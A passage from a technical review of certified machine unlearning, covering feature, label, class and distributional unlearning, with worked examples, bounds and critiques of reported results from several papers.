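| Malware | 6.82 s | 0.02 s | 0.63 s |
| Adult | 2.94 s | 0.005 s | 0.03 s |
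| Diabetis | 0.007 s | 0.0001 s | 0.0002 s |

The paper prints the first-order time on Spam as 0.04 milliseconds, but its own speed-up factor for that entry implies 0.04 seconds.

On Spam, the second-order update took more than three times as long as retraining. About 90% of its time is spent inverting the Hessian, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features. A developer could invert the Hessian in advance, but the proof does not cover doing so for feature changes. The first-order update is very fast in every case but needs much more noise. All four models retrain in under seven seconds, so the second-order update would be useful mainly on datasets with far more examples but not many more features.

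### A memorised telephone number

The other two experiments used neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so neither result has a certificate. Both networks are also tiny by current standards.

In the first, Warnecke and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step, to write text one character at a time. The network had 3.3 million parameters. The training text was *Alice in Wonderland* with an added sentence that gave a telephone number of 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits, repeated often enough to affect between 200 and 2,000 training points. The network memorised the number and completed the sentence with it.

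To unlearn the number, they replaced its digits with other characters, which changes both features and labels. Phrases from the book, such as "into the garden", worked best as replacements. The updated network completed the sentence with new text in the style of the book, rather than with the number or the replacement. The second-order update took less than 30 seconds. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for small edits and declined for larger ones. Fine-tuning on the corrected text kept accuracy high but often left the number in the network.

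They measured memorisation by exposure, which compares the inserted number with all other strings of the same length. If Q is the set of possible strings and the model ranks the inserted one r-th by likelihood, its exposure is log₂|Q| − log₂ r. The maximum is log₂|Q|, reached at rank one, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out. For the original model, the reported exposures are higher than this maximum at every length:

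| Digits | Maximum exposure | Reported, original model | Reported, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 43 ± 19 | 39 ± 21 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 70 ± 26 | 31 ± 44 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109 ± 16 | 50 ± 50 |
| 20 | 66.4 | 99 ± 52 | 57 ± 73 |

A larger alphabet does not explain the excess. An exposure of 43 for five characters would require at least 388 symbols, and Warnecke and colleagues count 10¹⁵ possible strings for 15 characters, so they used only digits. A more likely explanation is that the ranks are estimates. For 15 digits, they scored 10⁷ of the 10¹⁵ strings. If they fitted a smooth curve to such a sample and read the rank off its tail, the estimated rank could be far below one. An exposure of 109 corresponds to about 10⁻³³ of all strings, but a single string is already 10⁻¹⁵ of them. The high values still indicate strong memorisation, but their sizes have no literal meaning.

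The low values are also odd. The reported exposure was below 0.001 after either update and exactly zero, "by design", for retraining. An exposure of zero means that the model ranks the number last of all possible strings, and there is no reason to expect that from a model that wasn't trained on the number. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) calculates that random ranking gives a median exposure of about 1 and a mean of about 1.44. The zeros for retraining therefore appear to have been assumed rather than measured.

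Warnecke and colleagues tried three replacements for each number and kept the one with the lowest exposure. If the goal is to match retraining, the replacement should instead give a typical exposure of around 1. An exposure below 0.001 puts the number among the least likely 0.07% of strings, and a rank that low could lead someone to suspect that the number had been removed. The other replacements gave exposures between 0.01 and 0.3, which also make extraction very unlikely and are slightly closer to what retraining should give.

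### Flipped image labels

The second experiment changed only labels. Warnecke and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They then swapped some labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, as an attacker might. The swaps reduced accuracy from 87% by about ten points on average. They tried to undo the damage by using unlearning to correct the labels in batches of 512 pictures.

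With 2,500 flipped labels, the first-order update, the second-order update and fine-tuning all brought accuracy close to its original level. With 10,000, a fifth of the training set, none of the three repaired the model sufficiently. The number of flips did not affect sharding, because it retrains every shard on the corrected labels, but its accuracy was the lowest of all the methods. The first-order update and fine-tuning took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8 seconds, while full retraining took over 15 minutes.

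Accuracy is a weak measure of unlearning here. The updates changed only the last, fully connected layers, so the earlier layers kept whatever they had learned from the false labels. Fine-tuning matched the first-order update's accuracy, but in the telephone experiment it had kept accuracy high without reliably removing the number.

### Features that spread through a graph

Much of the later work on certified feature unlearning concerns graphs. In a social network, for example, each person is a node with features such as age, and edges connect friends. A graph model combines each node's features with those of its neighbours before it classifies the node, so deleting one person's features also changes the model's inputs for other people.

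*Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) gave the first certificates for this setting. Its model, a simple graph convolution, averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, repeats this K times, and trains a linear classifier on the averages. In the paper, node feature unlearning means deleting all of one node's features and its label but keeping its edges. In a table with one row per person, this clears a row, whereas feature revocation removes a column.

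The Newton step works as before, except that the change in the gradient now includes a term for every training node whose average has changed. For a node of degree d, meaning its number of edges plus one for itself, the bound on the residual is

‖∇L(w⁻; D')‖ ≤ γ(2Cλ + (Cγ₁ + λC₁)d)² / (λ⁴(m − 1)).

Here m is the number of training nodes, and γ, C and λ have the same meaning as in the single-point bound of Guo and colleagues. The new constants C₁ and γ₁ limit the size of the loss's first derivative and how fast it changes. The bound grows with the square of the degree d, because a person with many friends contributes to many averages. It does not depend on K, because further averaging spreads the person's features over more nodes but their total weight across all the averages never exceeds d.

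As with deletion, the worst-case bound is too loose to use. Chien and colleagues usually set λ = 0.01, σ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, which allows a total residual of about 0.023. For a node of degree 5 among 1,000 training nodes, the worst-case bound for logistic regression is about 44,000. They therefore used a data-dependent bound and retrained whenever the budget ran out. On Cora, a small citation network, they removed 20% of the nodes completely, including their edges. Test accuracy was 0.1% lower than with retraining after every request, and the process was about four times as fast.

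Clearing a person's features does not stop the model from inferring them. The person's node keeps its edges, so its average now consists of its neighbours' features. In many networks people mostly connect to others like themselves, so these features may reveal a lot about the deleted ones. The retrained reference model has the same information, so the certificate does not rule out this inference.

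### Scaling to a billion edges

The method of Chien and colleagues recomputes the averages after each request, and on a large graph this takes nearly as long as retraining. Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, avoid the recomputation with ScaleGUN, which passes a node's feature values to its neighbours only when the amount waiting to be passed exceeds a threshold. To delete a node's features, ScaleGUN subtracts them at that node and spreads only the correction, so most of the graph doesn't change.

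The averages are then approximate, but the certificate applies to the exact ones. Yi and Wei split the residual into two parts. One is the usual error of the Newton step, computed on the approximate averages. The other is the difference between the gradients on the exact and the approximate averages, which they bound using the threshold. For each feature, the approximation error is at most √n·K·r, where n is the number of nodes, K the number of averaging steps and r the threshold. A lower threshold therefore leaves more of the budget for unlearning but requires more computation. Only the Newton error accumulates across requests, because the approximation error depends just on the current state of the averages.

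One test of feature unlearning used ogbn-papers100M, a citation network with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges, with ε = 1. Deleting the features of 2,000 nodes took about 45 seconds on average, compared with 5,400 seconds for retraining. After 10,000 deletions, accuracy had fallen from 59.72% to 59.45%, while the retrained model stayed at 59.99%. The affected nodes are less than 0.01% of the graph, so the retrained model's accuracy could hardly have changed. The test shows that unlearning was fast and accuracy stayed stable, but it is too insensitive to detect whether the deleted features still have any influence.

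Yi and Wei set δ to one divided by the number of nodes, which they describe as a typical privacy requirement. If δ for the Malware classifier above were similarly set to one divided by the number of training examples, it would be about 0.000025 instead of 0.01, and the noise would have to be about 50% larger. ScaleGUN also runs on deeper graph networks, but without a certificate. Not all certified graph methods cover features. *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the deletion of node features among the uses of unlearning but defines its certificate only for deleted edges.

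### Removing a column from every node

Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, return to columns. They remove k of F features from every node in order to make a model fairer. They argue that the bound of Warnecke and colleagues is impractical for this purpose because it grows with the number of affected examples, and here the edit affects all of them. For the same graph model and the same Newton step, their Theorem 2 gives

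‖∇L(w⁻; D')‖ ≤ γ/(λ²m) · [2C + C₁√((F − k)m/F)]².

As the number of training nodes m grows, this bound levels off at γC₁²(F − k)/(Fλ²). Kose and colleagues present it as the first bound for feature unlearning that grows more slowly than the number of affected examples. They say it also holds for tabular data, which can be treated as a graph without edges.

Strangely, the bound shrinks as k, the number of removed features, grows. The paper's Credit Defaulter dataset has 13 features and 18,000 training nodes. With λ set to 10, the bound is 0.0026 if the developer removes no features, 0.0016 for five, and less than a millionth for all thirteen. But if the developer removes nothing, the gradient does not change, so the true residual is zero.

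This happens because the proof bounds the change in the gradient by splitting it into three pieces and adding up their largest possible lengths. Two pieces come from the old gradient, one for the retained columns and one for the removed columns. The third is the new gradient on the retained columns. When k is small, the old and new gradients on the retained columns nearly cancel, but the proof adds their lengths without accounting for this. Only the third piece depends on k. It has F − k entries, so its largest possible length shrinks with every column removed. The bound therefore depends on k only through the number of columns that remain, and k does not act as a measure of the size of the edit.

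To keep the third piece small, the proof assumes that the features are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance, and independent across nodes. It then treats the piece as a sum of m independent Gaussian vectors with fixed coefficients. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum's length grows only as √m. But the coefficients are derivatives of the loss, so they depend on the labels and the features. If a retained column is a proxy for a removed one that predicted the label, most terms point the same way and the sum grows as m. In the two-feature example of the previous section, each example adds 0.8 on average.

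The first two pieces contain a simpler error. The penalty is counted once per training node, so at the optimum the gradients of the m losses add up to −λm times the weights, a sum whose length can reach Cm. The proof uses C instead of Cm. Restoring the factor m makes the bound for logistic regression roughly m/λ² or more. For five features on Credit Defaulter, the bound rises from 0.0016 to about 180.

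In general, a bound on the residual cannot be right if it levels off as the dataset grows. With more data, the updated and retrained weights each settle at fixed values, which usually differ slightly. The residual is a sum over all the training nodes, so it then grows in proportion to m. The corrected bound of Warnecke and colleagues grows at the same rate when every example is affected and the penalty per example stays fixed.

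Kose and colleagues also compared the updated model directly with a retrained one and found that the two performed almost identically, so the fairness results do not depend on the theorem. They removed the features most correlated with a sensitive attribute and measured the gap, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset (attribute) | Features removed | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
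|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter (age) | 5 of 13 | 67.6%, 69.8% | 21.2, 11.0 |
| German Credit (gender) | 5 of 27 | 60.1%, 60.6% | 34.7, 9.5 |
| Recidivism (race) | 4 of 18 | 88.0%, 89.6% | 9.6, 6.8 |
| Pokec-z (region) | 4 of 277 | 67.1%, 66.9% | 5.7, 3.7 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen features left the gaps about as large as before, so the improvement came from the choice of features. Retraining without those features would have produced it too, but the update was 12 to 23 times faster.

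None of the gaps closed completely. Kose and colleagues prove that the difference between the groups' average scores is at most proportional to the length of the vector of correlations between the features and the attribute. Removing correlated columns shortens this vector, but its length reaches zero only when no remaining feature is correlated with the attribute. They note that removing every feature would achieve this but make the classifier useless.

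### Certified label unlearning since 2025

There is very little work on certified label unlearning. Kose and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for unlearning features and labels and found that only the one by Warnecke and colleagues had a certificate. Kose and colleagues suggest that their own bound could help with label unlearning, but they don't prove any results for it.

Other recent certificates are for deleting training examples. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), which weights examples by their value to the model, defines certified unlearning as closeness to a model retrained without the deleted examples. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) also certifies the removal of training examples. Wang and Wang's definition would permit changed labels, since it compares the model with one retrained on any edited dataset, but their framework addresses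 data divided by feature among several organisations.

Most research on wrong labels takes a different approach. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) treats the examples that a filter identifies as mislabelled as the forget set, and uses a model retrained without them as the reference. Its definition requires a similar output distribution but sets no ε or δ. A developer could delete the same examples with a certified method, but would lose the pictures along with their labels. For logistic regression, the argument for label flips in the previous section would allow a certificate that keeps the examples, but no published experiment seems to test one.

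## Removing a whole class or data distribution

Class unlearning removes a category from a classifier by deleting every training example that belongs to it. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) defines the forget set as all the examples with one label and the retained set as all the others. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retained set alone.

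Class unlearning removes a class's pictures and labels together, so it is an ordinary deletion with a very large forget set. A developer can stop a classifier from answering "automobile" more quickly by deleting the output for that label or adding a filter that blocks the answer, but both methods leave every other weight as it was after training on automobiles. Replacing the label keeps the pictures in the training data under another name.

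For tasks with several classes, Guo and colleagues trained one logistic regression per class to separate it from the others. If a classifier built this way covers ten kinds of object, deleting all the automobiles leaves the automobile regression with no positive examples, and the developer can drop it. The other nine regressions each lose thousands of negative examples and need an unlearning update.

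### Five thousand deletions in one step

The Newton step works for a batch of examples as well as for one, but the worst-case residual grows with the square of the batch's size. For m examples deleted together, Guo and colleagues prove that

‖∇L(w⁻; D')‖ ≤ 4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)).

The constants are those of the single-point bound, which is the case m = 1.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples in ten equal classes. For removing a whole class, the factor m²/(n − m) is 5,000²/45,000, or about 556. For removing one example, it is 1/49,999. The worst-case bound for the class is therefore about 28 million times the bound for one example.

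The worst-case formula is useless for a deletion of this size. With logistic regression and λ = 0.001, the bound for the class is about 560 million, but if the developer did nothing, the residual would be at most 2mC, or 10,000. The bound falls below 10,000 only when λ exceeds about 0.24, a penalty more than 200 times stronger.

Deleting the examples one at a time and recomputing the Hessian for each makes the total bound grow roughly linearly instead, to about 5,300 times the single-point bound. But this takes far longer. On the MNIST task of Guo and colleagues, retraining is faster once there are more than 390 separate removals.

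The much smaller data-dependent bound is more promising. Its running total grew roughly linearly whether Guo and colleagues removed digits one at a time or in batches of ten, but they did not try batches of thousands. A developer would have to compute the bound for a particular class to find out whether deleting it fits the noise budget.

### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) introduced deletion capacity, the largest number m of training examples that a method can delete while meeting its ε and δ and keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. This must hold even if an adversary chooses the m examples. The definition limits the loss because a model made only of noise can satisfy a certificate and still be useless.

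For n examples and a model with d parameters, methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete about n/√d examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sekhari and colleagues reach at least n/d^(1/4) for convex losses with a method that takes the deleted examples into account. With 50,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, that is 500 deletions versus 5,000, so the choice of method could determine whether a whole class can be removed. Huang and Canonne later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods based on differential privacy in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023).

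*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) removed the dependence on d. Its method starts from the old weights, minimises the loss on the retained data to a set precision, and adds noise. If the loss has a single minimum, the method can delete a constant fraction of the dataset however many parameters the model has.

No method can guarantee low loss after deleting more than a constant fraction of the data, because even perfect retraining loses accuracy when the deletions are one-sided. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the average of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, under squared error. The best estimate is 1/2. If someone deletes only 1s, the retrained estimate falls, and the excess loss reaches 0.01 once a sixth of the data is gone.

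Deleting a class is one-sided in the same way, but deletion capacity is a poor measure of success here because it uses the loss on new data from the original distribution. That distribution still contains automobiles, so failing to recognise them raises the loss. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues define a second capacity that fits better. It draws the retained data from the distribution the model should serve, allows any forget set, and measures the loss only on that distribution.

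Under this definition, their first method can fail on a single deleted example, because an extreme example can pull the trained model so far from the retrained one that starting from the old weights takes longer than starting from scratch. They restore the constant fraction by training with a robust form of gradient descent, which gives unlearning a good starting point whatever the forget set contains. The developer has to choose this training method before any deletion request arrives.

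These methods also differ in what the developer has to keep. Guo and colleagues' method needs the whole retained set at the time of deletion. Sekhari and colleagues' method needs only the model, the examples to delete and some stored statistics whose size does not grow with the dataset. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that the model and the examples to delete may not be enough on their own, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, the datasets {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} both have an average of 2, but deleting the 1 changes the average to 3 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Storing the number of examples is enough to solve this case. More generally, the paper proves lower bounds on how much a learning algorithm must memorise about its training data to handle arbitrary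 deletions.

### Why a class is harder than a random sample

At the trained weights, the gradients of all the examples, each including its share of the penalty, sum to zero. The gradients in a random sample also nearly cancel, so deleting m random examples leaves a gradient that typically grows as √m. The gradients of a single class may all point in similar directions, and their sum then grows as m. Deleting a class of 5,000 examples could therefore make the Newton step about 70 times as long, and the residual about 5,000 times as large, as deleting 5,000 random examples would.

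Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that existing certificates based on Newton steps implicitly assume a random forget set. The batch bound above holds for any m examples, whether or not they are chosen at random. But the practical problem Guo and Cao describe is real, because a biased forget set moves the optimum further and the certificate then needs more noise.

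In their experiments, they deleted examples mainly from a few chosen classes and measured the shift in the data by the KL divergence. For two distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q/p) over examples drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The main tests used a shift of 0.104. Completely deleting one of ten equal classes would give almost the same divergence in class proportions, ln(10/9) ≈ 0.105, with q as the retained data and p as the original.

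The remedy is to take several Newton steps, each short enough to stay within a trust region, where the quadratic approximation should be reliable. If the loss falls by much less than the approximation predicted, the algorithm rejects the step and shrinks the region. The table compares this method with a single damped Newton step designed for neural networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost, single step | Accuracy lost, trust region | Time, single step | Time, trust region |
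|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 points | 1.4 points | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3 points | 3.2 points | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.2 points | 4.1 points | 105 s | 355 s |

The losses are relative to retrained models. When Guo and Cao deleted up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 examples at random, the number deleted made almost no difference to the loss of accuracy, so the bias of the forget set mattered more than its size. The trust-region certificate is weaker than it looks because it needs an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change within each region, and the implementation starts from a numerical estimate of that limit and adjusts it by a fixed rule. If the limit is too low, the noise is too small for the stated ε.

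*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) analyzes how much computation unlearning takes, in theory and without experiments. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, the number of Newton steps has a main term proportional to √(se/μ), plus a logarithmic term for the required precision. Here s is the fraction of the data removed, μ is the strength of the penalty, and e is the length of the average gradient of the removed examples, penalty included, at the original weights. e measures how badly the original model predicts those examples. If e stays the same, going from one deleted example in 50,000 to a tenth of the data makes the main term about 70 times larger.

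They also bound the distance between the original and the retrained weights by se'/μ, where e' is the same gradient length at the retrained weights. If the retrained model predicts the deleted data well, the two models are close and unlearning is easy. The retrained model often predicts a deleted random sample well, but it gets every example of a deleted class wrong because it has never seen the label.

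### What retraining does with the missing class

A classifier trained without a class still assigns pictures of that class to one of the remaining classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, and it labelled most automobile pictures as trucks, the most similar remaining class. In a plot of the network's internal features, the automobile and truck pictures formed a single cluster, whereas they form separate clusters in the original model.

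Unlearning should reproduce this behaviour, but many methods only suppress the label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built an attack that detects the difference:

1. The attacker trains a few models without the forgotten class, or in some tests just one.
2. For each remaining class, such as trucks, the attacker fits a simple classifier that uses only the model's score for that class to tell its pictures from those of the other remaining classes.
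3. The attacker checks what share of the forgotten class's pictures each of these classifiers accepts, and picks the class with the highest share. For automobiles this is trucks, at 90%.
4. The attacker repeats the truck test on the suspect model. A share far from 90% suggests that nobody retrained it.

Ten earlier unlearning methods gave shares between 6.5% and 77%. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, where retrained models classify beavers as shrews. The share there was 75% for retraining and between 4.5% and 57% for the earlier methods. In a broader CIFAR-10 comparison, eight of the ten methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to exactly zero, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have passed all eight.

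Deleting the output and rescaling the other probabilities doesn't reproduce retraining either. Suppose the original model gives a picture a 90% chance of being an automobile, 6% of being a truck and 4% of being a ship. Rescaling gives 60% for truck and 40% for ship, but a retrained model usually gives the more similar class a larger share. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore multiply each rescaled probability by exp(βs), where s is the similarity between that class and the forgotten one, and they set β to 10. If s is 0.2 for trucks and 0 for ships, the truck's share rises to about 92%. They then fine-tune the model towards these probabilities on the forgotten pictures, while training it normally on the rest. This raised the share of automobiles that pass the truck test to 84%, close to the 90% for a retrained model.

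The new method has no certificate, and a stronger attack could distinguish its models from retrained ones 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If δ is negligible, a certificate with parameter ε limits the accuracy of any such attack to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If accurate, the 71% figure rules out any ε below 0.9, but it was estimated from only three models of each kind. The attack was about as accurate against an older method, SCRUB, at 72%, but SCRUB scored only 10% on the truck test. Doing well against one attack is therefore weak evidence of doing well against another, whereas a certificate would limit the accuracy of all of them.

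Even with a perfect certificate for unlearning the automobile class, a model could still be used to find cars. It would label most of them "truck", so that label would identify them in a collection of photographs without trucks. The certificate would also not cover cars in the background of pictures with other labels, because those pictures stay in the retained set.

### Distributional unlearning

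Some categories are too mixed up with the rest of the data for a simple deletion to work, and others are too large to delete completely at a reasonable cost. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask which examples to delete, and how few, so that the remaining data no longer resemble an unwanted distribution. Let p₁ be the distribution to forget, p₂ the one to keep, and p the distribution of the edited data. They require

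KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ β.

The first condition sets how far the edited data must be from the unwanted distribution, and the second sets how close they must stay to the wanted one.

The two conditions can conflict. For Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, write K for KL(p₁‖p₂). A removal level α up to K costs nothing, because keeping only wanted data achieves it. Beyond that, the smallest possible β is

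β = (√α − √K)².

For example, let both distributions have variance 1, with p₁ centred on 0 and p₂ on 2, so that K = 2. Reaching α = 4.5 requires data centred on 3, past the centre of the wanted distribution, and gives β = 0.5. Deleting unwanted examples can only move the average, which starts between 0 and 2, towards 2. To go further, the developer would have to edit the wanted data too.

### From edited data to a model's loss

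Both conditions concern the data. Allouah and colleagues connect them to a model through the log-loss, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Let h be the predictor with the lowest possible log-loss on p. Compared with the best predictor for each distribution, the log-loss of h is

at least α − KL(p₁,X‖p_X) higher on the unwanted distribution, and

at most β − KL(p₂,X‖p_X) higher on the wanted one.

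The subscript X means that the divergence compares only the inputs, without their labels.

The term for the inputs can cancel the removal guarantee completely. For example, if no cats are removed from CIFAR-10, they make up a tenth of the data, and their pictures appear in no other class, so KL(p₁‖p) is ln 10, or about 2.3. The untouched dataset therefore meets a removal threshold of α = 2. But the divergence between the inputs is also ln 10, so the guaranteed increase in loss is at most zero, as expected for a model trained on every cat.

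If the developer deletes all the cats, both divergences become infinite and the bound is undefined. A predictor's outputs on cats then have no effect on its loss on p. A real model's outputs on cats depend on how it generalises, as with the automobiles that were classified as trucks.

The log-loss is also an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. A model that gives the correct label a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ on 1% of the unwanted inputs, and a probability of 1 on the other 99%, has an average loss of 1. A guaranteed increase in loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model does badly on most of the unwanted distribution.

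### Choosing which examples to delete

The simplest strategy deletes unwanted examples at random. Allouah and colleagues propose starting with those furthest from the average of the wanted data, because they shift the edited data most towards the unwanted distribution. For one-dimensional Gaussians that are close together, they prove a quadratic improvement. Ignoring constants, if random deletion can keep 1% of the unwanted examples, selective deletion can keep 10% for the same β.

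The experiments used synthetic Gaussian data, online comments, text messages and images, and retrained a model on the edited data for each real dataset. The table gives the share of unwanted examples that had to be deleted to reach a set target. For the Gaussian data, the target was half the divergence from the unwanted distribution that deleting every unwanted example would give. For the comments and text messages, it was half the model's original recall on the unwanted texts, and for the images, it was half the model's original accuracy on cats.

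| Data to forget | Random | Selective | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, close to the wanted data | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Gaussian, far from the wanted data | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Comments with profanity | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The 72% saving comes from synthetic data that match the theory's assumptions. On real data, the best of several scoring rules saved between 15% and 38%. On the comments, two of the four rules did no better than random deletion.

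A distribution's influence can persist after most of its examples are deleted. In the profanity test, the model's task was to detect toxic comments, and the unwanted distribution was the comments containing any of five common swear words, which made up 8.6% of the training data. The model's recall on these comments stayed near 0.88 until Allouah and colleagues had deleted about 80% of them. The model probably learned much of what it needed to recognise them from other toxic comments.

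Deleting half of the cat images halved the model's accuracy on cats and left its accuracy on the other nine classes at about 82%. The remaining cat images stay in the training data, and the model still recognises many of them. This may be acceptable if the aim is to weaken a topic, but it does not help a person whose picture is in the half that stays.

Selecting which examples to delete changes the dataset but not the model, so the developer still has to retrain or apply a certified update. A smaller forget set helps with the certified update. For example, deleting 2,500 cat examples instead of 4,000 cuts the batch bound by a factor of about 2.6. But selective deletion deliberately creates a biased forget set, which tends to leave a larger residual than a random set of the same size.

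### Replacing divergence with a statistical test

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restate the two conditions in terms of how well a test can tell the distributions apart. For two distributions P and Q, their trade-off function T(P, Q) gives the lowest possible rate of missing examples from Q for each rate of false alarms on examples from P. The edited data must satisfy

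T(p, p₁) ≤ f and T(p, p₂) ≥ g,

where f and g are reference curves that the developer chooses. The first condition makes edited and unwanted data at least as easy to tell apart as f specifies, and the second makes edited and wanted data at least as hard to tell apart as g specifies.

A natural reference is a pair of Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by a for removal and by b for preservation. With a = 2, some test correctly identifies at least 64% of unwanted examples while mistaking 5% of edited examples for unwanted ones. With b = 0.5, no test that mistakes 5% of edited examples for wanted ones can correctly identify more than about 13% of wanted examples.

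For Gaussian data, the best achievable combination of a and b is a = Δ + b, where Δ is the distance between the unwanted and wanted means in standard deviations. Substituting α = a²/2 and β = b²/2 gives the frontier of Allouah and colleagues. Pandey and Kulkarni prove this result for any number of dimensions and derive similar results for other families, including Poisson distributions, which can describe how often a word occurs in a text.

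Their conditions imply the KL conditions and are stricter. For example, the untouched CIFAR-10 data pass the KL test for cats at α = 2 but fail the new removal condition for every a > 0. Cats are a tenth of the data, so a test that raises a false alarm on a share t of the data can catch at most a share 10t of the cats. The Gaussian reference requires a higher detection rate than that when t is small. The same argument applies whenever a random sample of the unwanted data remains, however small its share.

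The results for actual deletion algorithms avoid this requirement because they replace the edited data with a single fitted Gaussian. Even then, Pandey and Kulkarni guarantee a removal level of only Δ − b for random and selective deletion, although Δ + b is possible in principle. The developer has to estimate the means from a finite sample, so b cannot be zero. With 1,000 wanted examples, 250 remaining unwanted examples and Δ = 2, random deletion has a b of at least 0.4 even before sampling error, which limits the removal level a to 1.6.

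The guarantee for a model again comes from the data. For any measurement with values between −1 and 1, such as a rescaled error rate, the second condition limits how much its average can differ between edited and wanted data. With b = 0.5, the limit is about 0.39. The first condition is weaker because it guarantees only that some measurement differs between edited and unwanted data. That measurement might be unrelated to the developer's reason for removing the comments, such as their length.

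Both versions of distributional unlearning need two sets of examples, one from the unwanted distribution and one from the wanted distribution. Pandey and Kulkarni assume that the examples have already been sorted. The profanity experiment sorted comments using a list of five words. A hostile comment that contains none of the five ends up in the wanted data, and the preservation condition then helps keep its influence in the model.

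## Erasing information about an attribute instead of the influence of its column

In the two-feature example, retraining without the column s gives a model that predicts 0.8p. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with s, because p does, and an update that matched retraining perfectly would keep that correlation. Someone who asks a developer to forget s may want to remove the column's influence, so that the model learned nothing from it, or to remove information about the attribute, so that the model's output doesn't reveal it, and meeting one request does not guarantee meeting the other.

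The two-feature example removes the influence of s but leaves information about it. For the reverse case, let s and p be jointly Gaussian and change the target to y = p. A model trained without s now predicts p. The predictor p − 0.8s is independent of s, because subtracting 0.8s removes exactly the part of p that varies with s. But it needs s as an input for every person and gives it a weight of −0.8, while the retrained model gives it no weight. This predictor therefore fails the comparison with retraining, even though it hides the attribute. It is also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.64, compared with 0 for the retrained model.

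### Independence as the definition

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) defines feature unlearning by how much information a model's output carries about an attribute. A model has unlearned an attribute s if its output ŷ is independent of s, so that ŷ has the same distribution for every value of s. One motivating case is a recruiting model that favoured men. Deleting explicit mentions of gender did not fix it, because details such as attendance at a women's college still revealed gender. The definition does not compare the model with a retrained one, so an auditor needs only the model's outputs and each person's value of s.

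Exact independence is hard to reach, so Xu and Strohmer also allow a small amount of mutual information, I(ŷ; s). This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of ŷ and s and the one they would have if they were independent, and it is zero only when they are. A second limit, on how far the loss may rise above the best achievable, excludes models that give everyone the same answer. Xu and Strohmer call these limits ε and δ, but they are unrelated to the parameters of a certificate.

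Fano's inequality converts the first limit into a bound on how accurately anyone can guess s from ŷ. If s divides the population into two equal groups and the mutual information is 0.01, measured with natural logarithms, the accuracy cannot exceed about 57%. At 0.1 the limit is about 72%. The same limits apply to guesses based on anything computed from ŷ alone. For comparison, the retrained model in the original two-feature example has a mutual information of about 0.51 if the features are Gaussian.

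To approach independence, Xu and Strohmer train the model to minimise

(1 − κ) · (prediction loss) + κ · I(ŷ; s),

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance. Training can start from the existing weights or from scratch. For each small batch of examples, the algorithm estimates the mutual information between the predictions and s, then takes a gradient step on the combined loss. This is a further training run, not a single cheap update. Fano's bound also requires the true mutual information, and the algorithm has only an estimate.

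They tested the method on four datasets, with gender, race or marital status as the attribute, and measured the gap between two groups' average predicted probabilities. The method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and this gap when predicting income and reoffending, but came slightly behind a competing method on bank marketing data and photographs of faces. A gap of zero would not prove that the predictions are independent of the attribute, because two groups' predictions can have the same average but different distributions.

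According to the paper's comparison of methods, the model needs s as an input during both training and use, as does calculating p − 0.8s. A developer who has deleted the attribute from its records could not run such a model, and a person who wants the attribute forgotten would have to keep supplying it.

### When the attribute predicts the task

Making the output independent of s increases the error when s helps to predict y. With the original target, y = s, the retrained model has a mean squared error of 0.36. An output independent of s can do no better than a constant, which has an error of 1.

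Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict with an identity:

I(y; ŷ) = I(y; ŷ | s) + I(s; ŷ) − I(s; ŷ | y).

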